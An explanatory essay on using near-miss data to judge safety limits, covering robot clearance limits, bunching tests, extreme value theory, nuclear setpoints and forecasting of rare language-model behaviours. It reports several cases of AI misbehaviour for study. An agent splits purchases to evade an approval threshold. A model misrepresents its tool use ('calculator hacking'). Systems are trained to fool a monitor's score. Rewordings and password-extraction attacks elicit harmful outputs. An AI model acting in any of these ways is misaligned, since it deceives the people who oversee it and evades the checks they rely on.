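McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a formal test that compares the two sides of a threshold directly. The analyst draws a histogram with narrow bars, none of which straddles the threshold, and smooths it separately on each side. The result is the difference between the logarithms of the two heights:

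θ = ln(height just above the threshold) − ln(height just below it)

If nobody adjusts their behavior to the threshold, θ should be close to zero. McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, where candidates can't fine-tune their share of the vote, and found no significant jump at the winning line. He did find a clear jump in votes on bills within the House, where members can bargain in advance.

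McCrary's test doesn't suit a limit that physically stops the robot. Enforcement makes clearances under 0.50 m rare whatever the robot has learned, so there would almost always be a jump at the limit. The test works better for a limit that triggers a review or a penalty but still allows actions on both sides of it. In an invented example, a purchasing agent needs approval to spend more than $100 at once, and the smoothed counts are 120 purchases per $10 just below the limit and 40 just above it. Then θ is ln 40 − ln 120, or about −1.1, meaning a third as many purchases just above the limit as just below.

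Finding no jump doesn't prove that the limit has no effect. McCrary gives the example of teachers grading a test that sends low scorers to summer school. Suppose they lower the scores of some students who barely passed and would benefit from going, and raise the scores of an equal number who barely failed and would be harmed by going. The two changes cancel out, so the distribution of scores shows no jump at the passing mark.

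The data may also be too sparse to reveal a jump. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 of these tests on data from 36 publications, and in over 44% of the tests the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50%. The robot's operator would have the same problem, because with 17 trips expected in the band beside the limit, random variation would hide a true 50% increase about half the time.

People sometimes fail to respond to a threshold even when it costs them money. People with incomes just above the Pakistani thresholds would have had more money after tax if they had earned less. Even so, that income range contained 50–80% as many self-employed people as the curve predicted. An AI system may similarly show no bunching because it hasn't yet learned where the limit is.

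### When bunching is a problem

Bunching is evidence that a limit changes behavior, but the change may be what the operator wanted. Drivers who keep to a speed limit bunch just below it. If 0.50 m is the right distance for the robot to keep, a robot that follows the rule will also cluster just outside that distance. To conclude that the limit is badly placed, the operator needs separate evidence that it reduces performance or moves the risk somewhere else.

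Performance is the easier of the two to check. The operator can compare trip times, failed deliveries and calls for staff assistance on the same routes before and after the change.

Displaced risk is harder to find because it may not affect the quantity being limited. A robot might keep 0.50 m from pedestrians by driving closer to the curb, or by braking so suddenly that a cyclist behind it has to swerve. In both cases, its clearances from people in front would look better. The operator would also need to log distance from the road and time to collision, starting before the limit is enforced to have a baseline.

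The recorded number can also improve while the behavior stays the same. The journal version of *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching around the first threshold of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US benefit for low earners, but only among self-employed people. A simple model of tax evasion could explain the bunching, so these people may have changed the income they reported rather than how much they worked. Similarly, training an AI system against a monitor's score can lower the score without ending the behavior the score is meant to measure.

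### Before and after enforcement

Comparing the full near-miss distribution before and after enforcement can reveal changes far from the limit, which a bunching test would miss. However, other things that changed at the same time may also have caused the difference.

Crowding is one example. *EvoPlan* (2026) varied the number of pedestrians in a simulated factory from 0 to 50 while keeping the robot's missions and navigation software the same. With 10 pedestrians, or about one per 120 square meters, the robot kept roughly 1 m away from people and hit nobody. Above about one pedestrian per 60 square meters, its minimum distance from people fell sharply. With 50 pedestrians, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

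A change in the mix of busy and quiet trips can hide a limit's effect. Suppose that, of the 33 trips under 0.50 m in the invented log, 25 came from 2,000 trips at busy times and 8 came from 8,000 trips at quiet times. If half of the next 10,000 trips were at busy times, the same robot would make about 68 trips under 0.50 m. An operator who had retrained the robot with a new limit and still counted 33 would think the limit had done nothing, when it had prevented about half of the close passes. Comparing the logs separately for busy and quiet times avoids this mistake.

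Changes like these affect the bunching test less. A busier sidewalk would increase the counts at many distances, whereas a response to the limit should increase them mainly beside it. If crowds had caused the increase from 17 to 90 trips, the counts in neighboring bands should have grown by a similar factor.

The evidence is stronger still if the bunching disappears when the limit is removed. In 2008, Pakistan gave wage earners the option of a different tax schedule, which in effect removed the old thresholds for anyone trying to pay as little tax as possible. The bunching at those thresholds disappeared, and so did the shortage of people just above them. It's hard to think of another event that would have affected only those narrow income bands. But the reform applied to all wage earners at once, so there was no comparison group still facing the old thresholds.

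### Moving the limit on random trips

A randomized trial provides that comparison group. The operator could run 5,000 trips with a 0.50 m limit and 5,000 with a 0.60 m limit, assigning each trip at random. Random assignment would split busy and quiet times about evenly between the groups, along with any other conditions the operator hadn't thought of.

| Result of using 0.60 m instead of 0.50 m | Likely explanation |
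|---|---|
| Clearances and trip times are the same | The limit is inert over this range |
| The closest passes get wider, while ordinary passes and trip times barely change | The limit is working |
| Ordinary passes also get wider and trips take longer, with no sign of less danger | The limit is steering ordinary behavior |
| Clearances get wider, but there is more hard braking or driving near the curb | The limit is moving risk elsewhere |

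A trial of this size can easily detect a change in behavior. If the retrained robot bunches as before, about 45 of its 5,000 trips at the 0.50 m setting would fall between 0.50 and 0.55 m, compared with almost none at the 0.60 m setting. The trial is far too small to detect a difference in collisions, since the robot had none in the original 10,000 trips.

The operator also has to decide whether to change the run-time limit or the training limit. If the operator raises only the run-time limit to 0.60 m, a robot trained with a 0.50 m limit will still plan passes at 0.52 m and will stop more often. To find out how the limit affects what the robot learns, the operator needs to train a separate version at each setting.

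An operator needs to train several versions of the system at each setting of the limit, because training the same system twice can produce different behavior. *TASC* (2026), a study of robots moving through crowds, describes eight retrained controllers, four for each of two designs. Six stood still when there were no pedestrians, though all eight drove normally when there was at least one. An operator who trained only one controller per setting could mistake a quirk like this for an effect of the limit.

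Pedestrians who meet both versions of the robot on the same street can also complicate the trial, because their reaction to one version may depend on their experience with the other. Assigning whole neighborhoods or weeks to one setting reduces this problem, but a trial of 10,000 trips then has far fewer than 10,000 independent units to compare. The trial also shouldn't include any setting the operator considers unsafe.

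### Breaking a policy in compliant steps

All of these tests can miss a system that stays within its limit at every step and still does what the limit was supposed to prevent. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase over $100 and may not spend more than $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90 each. Each purchase is $10 under the approval limit, but together they come to $270, which is $20 over the daily limit.

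If the only automatic check is on individual purchases, nothing stops the third purchase. A log of single purchases would show a margin of $10 each time. A log of the running total would show the margin to the daily cap falling from $160 after the first purchase to $70 after the second and −$20 after the third. The operator could then enforce the cap before the third purchase and build a near-miss distribution from the daily totals.

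A bunching test might help, because an agent that splits large orders to avoid approval would make an unusual number of purchases just under $100. But five $60 purchases would also break the daily cap, without any bunching near $100. The agent might not be trying to evade the rule, either. Kurady and colleagues are concerned with ordinary workflows in which every component does its job correctly but nobody has checked the combined result.

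They define a **compositional policy violation** as a workflow in which every step satisfies the policy applied to it, but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy that governs it. They distinguish four types, and their examples of the other three come from insurance.

| Type | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum violation | Three $90 purchases exceed a $250 daily cap that no step checks | Keep a running total |
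| Threshold laundering | An applicant's past losses of $210,000 pass a $250,000 check, then a later document adds $75,000 | Repeat the check on the final total |
| Authority creep | An application has four problems, and three or more require a senior decision, but separate steps resolve or dismiss three of them first | Recount the problems from the original documents |
| Context collapse | A series of summaries drops four of the five facts that matter, so a human reviewer accepts an application that should have been referred | Make the decision again from the original file |

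Better monitoring of individual steps wouldn't catch any of these. In the threshold-laundering example, the step that applies the $250,000 rule runs before the last $75,000 arrives, and the step that processes the $75,000 doesn't apply the rule. A near-miss log for this workflow should therefore include the margin both at the check ($40,000) and at the decision (−$35,000).

Similarly, the robot could follow someone along a sidewalk for five minutes at 0.55 m without crossing a 0.50 m limit, but that person might reasonably object. Adding up the time the robot spends within 1 m of the same person would reveal the problem.

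Cumulative measures have weaknesses, several of which Kurady and colleagues acknowledge. A running total is wrong if the purchases are spread over accounts that the operator doesn't know are linked. If a step deletes the problems it dismisses, nobody can recount them later. Some recounts require judgment, such as deciding whether a discrepancy is serious. If a language model made the original judgment, a similar model checking it may repeat its mistakes. The paper's examples are illustrations, and it doesn't measure how often such violations occur in practice.

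### Caution that stops the task

A limit can also distort behavior by making a system so cautious that it stops doing its job. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complicated enough, its planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary maneuvers.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows each person's path perfectly, so better predictions alone would not solve this. When people walk toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, they leave no gap. A human pedestrian would keep walking and expect the others to make room, but a planner that treats people's paths as fixed can't plan for that.

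The arithmetic for a distance limit is similar. In a crowd with one person per square meter, a circle with a radius of 0.80 m contains two people on average. If people were scattered at random, a robot with a 0.80 m limit would have someone inside that circle about 87% of the time, so it could hardly move.

A robot that stops moving can have an excellent near-miss log. If it waits in an empty corner for ten minutes, its smallest clearance may be several meters, and the trip counts as one of the safest. The operator should also log how often the robot stops making progress, for how long, and whether it finishes the trip. If tightening the limit reduces close passes by 20% but the robot also completes 20% fewer trips through crowds, it may be no safer on the trips it completes.

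Excessive caution can also be dangerous. In one of Trautman's 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. Across the experiment, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that expected people to make room. At densities close to one person per square meter, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human driving the robot remotely. For this robot, a better model of pedestrians improved safety without a tighter limit.

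Training can produce freezing too. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, warn that setting a cost budget arbitrarily low can produce a policy that fails at its task. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, say that large collision penalties can have a similar effect. They gave their simulated robot smaller, graded penalties for getting close to people, and reduced those penalties as the crowd around it grew. In tests with up to 21 pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m space, the robot reached its goal in more than 99% of episodes and avoided all collisions in 86%. It froze much less than planners based on fixed geometric rules, which were safe but often got stuck.

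Penalizing delay too heavily creates the opposite problem. The robot in *TASC* received the same penalty for running out of time as for a collision. It rarely ran out of time, but its collision rate was 17.4% with ten pedestrians present. The researchers think both results probably occurred because the rewards discouraged waiting. Waiting also didn't protect the robot, because the simulated pedestrians would walk into it even when it had stopped. Real people usually walk around a stationary robot, so a brief stop is generally the safer failure and doesn't always mean the limit is too tight.

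## Estimating the rate of harm from near misses

The hypothetical robot touched nobody in 10,000 trips, but its true contact rate could still be above zero. A robot that averages one contact every 10,000 trips has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trips without any. An operator can put an upper bound on the rate from the number of trips alone, or try to estimate the rate from the distances of the closest passes.

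### What zero contacts prove

Suppose each trip has the same probability *p* of contact, whatever happened on the other trips. The chance of *n* trips without contact is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the **rule of three**: after *n* trials with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*.

For the robot, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record this long would happen less than 5% of the time.

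That bound is weak, because a fleet making a million trips a year could hit 300 people and still be within it. Lowering it to 1 in a million would take 3 million trips without contact, and a major change to the robot's software would restart the count. The rule also ignores the margins, so a robot that never came within 2 m of anyone would get the same bound as this one, which passed within 0.35 m of someone on 9 trips.

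### Extrapolating from the closest passes

**Extreme value theory** is a branch of statistics that estimates how often values more extreme than any in the data should occur. Hydrologists use it for floods. It relies on the mathematical result that, under fairly general conditions, the most extreme values in a large sample follow one small family of curves, whatever the distribution of the ordinary values. The operator therefore needs to model only the robot's closest passes, not its ordinary trips.

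One way to select the extremes is **block maxima**, which divides the log into equal blocks and keeps the most extreme value from each. The operator could split the 10,000 trips into 100 blocks of 100 and keep the closest pass in each block. If *x* is a measure that gets larger as passes get closer, the 100 values approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution:

*G*(*x*) = exp(−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

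*G*(*x*) is the probability that the worst value in a block is at most *x*. The location μ sets where the values center, the scale σ sets how spread out they are, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the most extreme values become rare.

The other way is **peaks over threshold**, which keeps every value beyond a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.80 m, the operator would keep 400 passes instead of 100. (This threshold is where the analyst starts treating a pass as extreme, and it doesn't have to match any limit on the robot.) The distance by which a pass went beyond the threshold is its excess, *y*. If the threshold is strict enough, the excesses approximately follow the **generalized Pareto distribution**:

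probability that an excess is greater than *y* = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When the shape is zero, the formula becomes *e*^(−*y*/σ), and each extra centimeter reduces the number of passes by the same proportion. With a negative shape, the number falls faster and reaches zero at *y* = σ/|ξ|, so the model gives closer passes zero probability. With a positive shape, the number falls more slowly, so very close passes are more common.

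Researchers disagree about which method is better. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, cite several studies that found peaks over threshold more accurate because it uses more of the data. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, chose block maxima to predict crash risk along a Miami street, arguing that peaks over threshold is very sensitive to the choice of threshold and needs extra steps when several readings come from the same event. The robot's log has few close passes and only one value per trip, so peaks over threshold suits it better.

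### The robot's contact rate

For the robot, the excess is 0.80 m minus the clearance, so contact happens at an excess of 0.80 m. Since 4% of trips have an excess, the formula becomes:

contact rate = 0.04 × (1 + ξ × 0.80/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose the best-fitting curve has a scale of 0.12 m and a shape of zero. It predicts 400 × *e*^(−0.30/0.12), or about 33 trips under 0.50 m, and about 9 under 0.35 m. Both match the log. Extending the curve to contact gives 0.04 × *e*^(−0.80/0.12), or about 5 contacts in 100,000 trips.

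Small changes in the shape make a large difference to this estimate:

| Shape (invented data, scale fixed at 0.12 m) | Estimated contact rate | Average trips per contact |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or lower | Zero | Contact is impossible |
| −0.1 | 7 in 10 million | 1.5 million |
| 0 | 5 in 100,000 | 20,000 |
| +0.1 | 2.4 in 10,000 | 4,100 |

With 400 excesses, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 1/√400, or 0.05, so its 95% range runs from about −0.1 to +0.1. Across that range, the estimated contact rate varies by a factor of more than 350. The upper end, 2.4 in 10,000, is only slightly lower than the 3 in 10,000 that the operator got from the rule of three, which requires no clearance measurements.

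Holding the scale fixed exaggerates the spread somewhat, because in a real fit a higher shape comes with a smaller scale so that the curve matches the same 400 passes. Allowing for this gives a range of roughly 3 in a million to 2 in 10,000. The upper end is still close to the bound from the rule of three.

The operator does gain a central estimate, which the rule of three can't provide. Shorter extrapolations from the log are also much less uncertain than long ones. With the scale fixed again, the estimated rate of passes closer than 0.20 m ranges from 0.4 to 7 in 10,000, a factor of about 18, compared with 350 for the longer extrapolation.

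### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too loose biases the result by mixing ordinary passes with extreme ones, while one that is too strict leaves too few values. At a threshold of 0.50 m, the robot's operator would have only 33 excesses, and the 95% range of the shape would widen to about ±0.34, which includes shapes for which contact is impossible.

Some analysts keep a fixed share of the most extreme values. Yue and colleagues list studies that used 5%, 10% and 12%, so the robot's 4% is slightly strict. Others plot the average excess against the threshold. The plot should be a straight line wherever the generalized Pareto distribution fits, and a flat one if the shape is zero. For the robot, the average excess should stay near 0.12 m whether the threshold is 0.80, 0.70 or 0.60 m. The analyst picks the loosest threshold beyond which the line looks straight, then checks that the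 fitted shape stays about the same at stricter thresholds.

But people can disagree about whether a noisy line is straight, so Yue and colleagues estimate the threshold along with the rest of their model. The model uses one curve for ordinary traffic conflicts and a generalized Pareto curve for extreme ones, and estimates the point where the two should join, which can vary with traffic conditions. On data from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, this method estimated crashes more accurately than choosing thresholds from plots did. An operator without such a model can repeat the calculation at several thresholds and report how much the estimate changes.

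### Predictions compared with recorded crashes

Roads are a good place to test these methods because police keep records of crashes. Yue and colleagues trace the idea to a 1996 study by Campbell and others. Songchitruksa and Tarko developed it further in 2006, using post-encroachment times to estimate right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights, as Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, a report on the same research, describes eight-hour recordings made with a Purdue University mobile traffic laboratory. At seven of twelve sites, the estimate fell within the range that the crash records allowed. This is encouraging for a method that uses no crash data, but the other five estimates were wrong by more than chance would explain.

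Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested whether simulated near misses could also predict crash frequency. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each of five intersections in Leeds, England, using a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They took the shortest time to collision in each conflict, fitted a generalized Pareto curve and scaled the result up to a year. They then compared the predictions with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023.

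When they fitted each of the five runs separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% range for the recorded crash rate. The predictions were off by an average of 0.61 crashes a year, at sites that averaged 1.1.

This test is lenient because crashes were so rare that the 95% ranges are wide. A site with three crashes in three years has a range of 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year, so a prediction almost five times too low would still count as correct.

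The predictions also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the runs. For a site with one recorded crash a year, averaging the separate fits predicted 1.79, but a single fit to the conflicts from all five runs predicted 0.01. Only three of the five single-fit predictions fell within range. Another weakness is that the researchers scaled the results to a full year as if every hour were like the simulated one, which they had matched to weekday rush-hour traffic.

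The near misses also have to be realistic. When Liu and colleagues used a standard rule-based driving model with its default settings, every prediction was either zero or invalid. The trained model produced realistic near misses but unrealistic crashes, and counting those crashes directly gave 47,304 a year at a site that had 2.67. An operator who tests a robot in simulation should therefore check the simulated close passes against real ones before extrapolating from them, and shouldn't assume that the simulated collisions are equally realistic.

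### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. They may test a model on thousands of prompts before releasing it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst cases in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

They use the **elicitation probability** instead of a distance. This is the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behavior in a single response. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. That prompt is closer to causing harm than one with a 1 in a million chance, even if the model refused both during testing.

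The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

A straight line here is equivalent to a zero shape for the robot. In a hypothetical example, 1 test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

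Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using generated prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts, was off by a factor of about 250. Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

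The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A low forecast gives false reassurance. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests.

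The forecasts can fail badly on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the method to user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They trace the errors to several causes. Random noise usually makes the forecast slightly too high, and a curved tail can make it too high or too low. If the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast will be too low. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimized to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. If those attacks have little in common with the other prompts, no method can forecast their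 effect from the other prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the model so that its highest scores followed the line more closely, instead of changing the forecasting method. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest risk. However, the training requires sets of prompts large enough to include the rare attacks.

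Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling thousands of responses takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from this unsafe version, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

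They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a simple rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. A test set should therefore include several wordings of each request. Angell and colleagues forecast the risk on unseen prompts accurately, but they had split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared on both sides of the split. Forecasting the risk for entirely new questions would be harder.

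Another option is to reach rare cases in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find a threshold that a modest share of prompts exceeds, generate more prompts like those, and repeat with a stricter threshold. If one prompt in ten passes the threshold at each of four stages, the final rate is 1 in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 responses, but the prompts come from random points in another model's representation of words. The researchers warn that these rates don't estimate how often users would see the behavior.

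OpenAI's deployment simulation uses realistic conversations and counts the bad responses directly. Its typical error was small, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports one estimate that was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted that 1.7 per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. The estimate was wrong mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Direct counting will also usually miss the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

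### When extrapolation goes wrong

Extrapolation only works if harms arise in the same way as near misses. Suppose the robot's usual close passes happen because it misjudges where people will walk. Separately, on 1 trip in 10,000, its camera fails to detect a person at all, and half of those trips end in a collision. These failures add 5 contacts per 100,000 trips, making the true rate twice the estimate from the curve. Yet there is a 61% chance that 10,000 trips would include no such collision, and the ordinary close passes would not reveal the problem.

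Traffic research has a similar gap. Anis and colleagues point out that most near-miss models consider only other vehicles and leave out curbs and barriers, which are involved in many severe crashes where a vehicle leaves the road. An operator can list the ways the robot could hit someone and identify which would produce close passes before a collision. The others, such as camera failure, need their own tests, and the operator should add their rates to the estimate from the curve.

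The mechanism can also change at short distances in a way that makes contact less likely. A pedestrian may ignore a robot 0.70 m away but jump aside at 0.20 m. The curve would then drop faster near zero, giving a negative shape. The shapes that Liu and colleagues fitted to conflicts from the trained driving model were all negative, between −0.53 and −0.04. That makes a negative shape plausible for the robot, but the operator can't get its value from data on cars in Leeds. Assuming −0.15 would imply that the robot can't hit anyone.

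The episodes also need to be independent. If the 400 close passes came in groups of four, perhaps because one delivery route passes a crowded bus stop, the operator would have only about 100 independent passes. The 95% range of the shape would double to ±0.2, and the upper estimate of the contact rate would rise to about 6 in 10,000 with the scale held fixed. The rule of three assumes independent trips, so its bound would also be too low.

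Finally, the estimate requires conditions to stay the same. An estimate from the old log will probably be too low if more of the robot's trips move to busy times. Language models have this problem too. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more within a single model's deployment than it changed between one model and the next, although OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during that time.

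One solution is to let the curve depend on conditions. In a driving simulator study by Cavadas and colleagues, 100 people completed 1,287 passing maneuvers and had nine head-on collisions. A model of head-on collision risk improved when it included the gap in oncoming traffic, the road's curvature and how closely the driver had followed the car in front. Adding the driver's gender improved it further. For the robot, the operator could include crowding and speed, or fit busy and quiet trips separately, though each fit would then use fewer close passes.

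### Heinrich's ratio

An older method assumes a fixed ratio between near misses and injuries instead of using a curve. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed the best-known ratio in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing minor incidents would reduce serious injuries in proportion.

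The robot's log contains no injuries, but the ratio gives very different estimates of how many there should have been, depending on what counts as a near miss. If all 400 passes under 0.80 m count, the robot should have caused about 39 minor injuries and at least one major one. If only the 9 passes under 0.35 m count, it should have caused about one minor injury, and a major one would be unlikely.

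The safety consultant Fred Manuele objected that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records are no longer available. He also pointed to insurance data in which small injury claims had fallen much faster than large ones, which shouldn't happen if the ratio between them were fixed. In traffic research, Cavadas and colleagues say a main advantage of extreme value theory is that it doesn't assume a fixed ratio, since such a ratio may not be stable and gives little information about how accidents physically happen.

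Defenders reply that Heinrich was describing groups of similar accidents, not every incident in a company. Paper cuts are no use for predicting explosions, but near misses with a forklift may be very useful for predicting forklift injuries. There is some evidence that minor and serious events share causes. In 2004, Wright and van der Schaaf compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries on British railways, and only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in how common they were. This supports using near misses to find out what to fix, but not multiplying them by a universal number to predict injuries.

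A ratio is more useful if the operator measures it for a single mechanism. Rule-based near misses need this approach because they have no distance to extrapolate. Suppose an airline agent cancels 10,000 reservations and skips the booking-date check on 200 of them (invented figures). If 3% of customers misstate the date, and the agent is equally likely to skip the check whether or not they do, about 6 of the 200 cancellations will be wrong and the other 194 will be near misses. The ratio can also change even if the agent doesn't. If customers discovered that the agent doesn't always check, and 30% of them began to misstate the date, the same 200 skipped checks would produce about 60 wrongful cancellations.

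## Placing the limit short of the harm

An estimated contact rate measures how dangerous the robot is without a limit, but it doesn't determine where the limit should go. The limit has to take effect before the robot reaches the harm boundary, because sensor readings are inexact and stopping takes time. The distance an operator deliberately leaves between the limit and the harm boundary is called the **back-off**.

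Nuclear engineers use measured errors to calculate the back-off. Hospitals and airlines often start from a record of what usually happens and put the limit where readings become rare. The two methods give almost the same limit for the invented robot, but only by coincidence.

### How nuclear plants choose a shutdown setting

A nuclear reactor has instruments that shut it down if a measurement such as pressure goes too high. Engineers call this shutdown a trip, and the value that causes it a trip setpoint. If a variable has a safety limit, US regulations require a setting at which the automatic action will correct the problem before the variable exceeds that limit. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how plants can comply and endorses an industry standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA).

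According to the preface of ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), setpoints used to drift out of compliance most often because plants left too little margin for instrument error. Some plants set the instrument exactly at the limit in their license, which left no margin.

The standard separates four values:

| Nuclear term | Meaning | Robot equivalent (invented data) |
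|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The value that the plant must not exceed | Contact, at 0 m |
| Analytical limit | The value at which the safety analysis assumes that protective action begins | 0.25 m, the robot's stopping distance |
| Limiting trip setpoint | The least cautious setting that still allows for errors | 0.35 m |
| Nominal trip setpoint | The setting that technicians actually enter | 0.35 m or slightly more |

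The gap between the analytical limit and the limiting trip setpoint has to cover random errors. Under the **95/95 rule**, the allowance for each source of random error must cover 95% of the instrument's errors from that source, with 95% confidence. Engineers only have a sample of those errors, so they widen the allowance until there is at most a 5% chance that the sample has led them to choose one that covers less than 95%.

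Suppose the errors in the robot's distance readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Only errors that make a person seem farther away are dangerous. If the operator knew the curve exactly, an allowance of 1.64 standard deviations, or about 5 cm, would be enough for 95% of readings. An operator who had to estimate the curve from test readings would need a more cautious limit, especially with few readings. The allowance would be about 2 standard deviations, or 6 cm, with 65 readings, and 2.9 standard deviations, or almost 9 cm, with only 10.

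An operator who doubts that the errors follow a bell curve can run 59 tests and use the largest error. The chance that 59 random errors all fall among the smallest 95% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the largest meets the 95/95 rule. If there isn't enough data for any statistical estimate, engineers following the standard choose a value that should bound the error, write down their reasons and treat that value as a 95/95 allowance.

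Engineers then combine the allowances. Independent errors rarely reach their extremes at the same moment, so adding the allowances together would overstate the total. The usual method is the **root sum of squares**:

combined allowance = √(*a*² + *b*² + …)

This doesn't work for errors that share a cause or always push in the same direction. Engineers generally add those in full.

### The robot's limit

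Suppose the robot slows to 1 m/s near people. It travels 0.05 m before the brakes act and another 0.20 m while braking, so its stopping distance is 0.25 m. The operator allows 0.06 m for errors in the distance readings and 0.08 m for variation in braking, which depends on the load, the slope and the pavement.

combined allowance = √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10 m

limit = 0.25 m + 0.10 m = 0.35 m

In the invented log, a limit at 0.35 m would have triggered on 9 of 10,000 trips. Adding the two allowances instead would give 0.14 m and a limit of 0.39 m. Based on the curve fitted to the log earlier, that limit would have triggered on about 13 trips.

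The 95% figure is a convention and isn't based on any estimate of harm. About one time in 20, the combined error could exceed 0.10 m and the robot would stop too late. If the robot would touch someone on about 50 trips in a million without a limit, and the limit prevented 95% of those contacts, the rate would fall to about 2.5 in a million. Covering 99.9% of errors would take an allowance of about 0.19 m. That would put the limit at 0.44 m, and a limit at that distance would have acted on about 20 trips.

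The answer also depends on which emergency the limit is for. ISA notes that a nuclear plant's setting must correct the most severe abnormal situation anticipated there. The robot's 0.35 m limit is for a robot that has already slowed to 1 m/s and a person who is standing still. At its full speed of 1.8 m/s, the robot would need about 0.74 m to stop with the same brakes, and the limit would have to be about 0.84 m.

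A moving pedestrian makes an even larger difference. Someone walking toward the slowed robot at 1.4 m/s would cover 0.63 m in the 0.45 seconds it takes to stop. Because this distance isn't a random error, the operator would have to add all of it to the 0.35 m limit, raising the limit to 0.98 m. Even a 0.80 m limit would have interrupted 400 trips, most of them ordinary passes. An operator who chooses 0.35 m should therefore record that the limit keeps a slow robot from driving into a stationary person but may not prevent a collision with someone walking toward it.

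### Checking the errors after the limit is in place

Instruments change with age, so plants test whether the original error estimates still hold. Before adjusting an instrument, technicians measure the value at which it trips, called the **as-found** reading. If this falls outside a set tolerance, they have to find out whether the instrument is working properly before returning it to service. The tolerance applies on both sides, because an instrument that trips too early also isn't behaving as the calculation assumed. A separate tolerance applies to the **as-left** reading, taken after any adjustment.

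Every month, the robot's operator could place a board exactly 0.35 m from the sensor and check that the reading is within, say, 4 cm of that distance. A reading of 0.41 m would mean the robot was stopping 6 cm too late. A reading of 0.29 m would mean it was stopping too early, which is safer for pedestrians but still suggests a fault.

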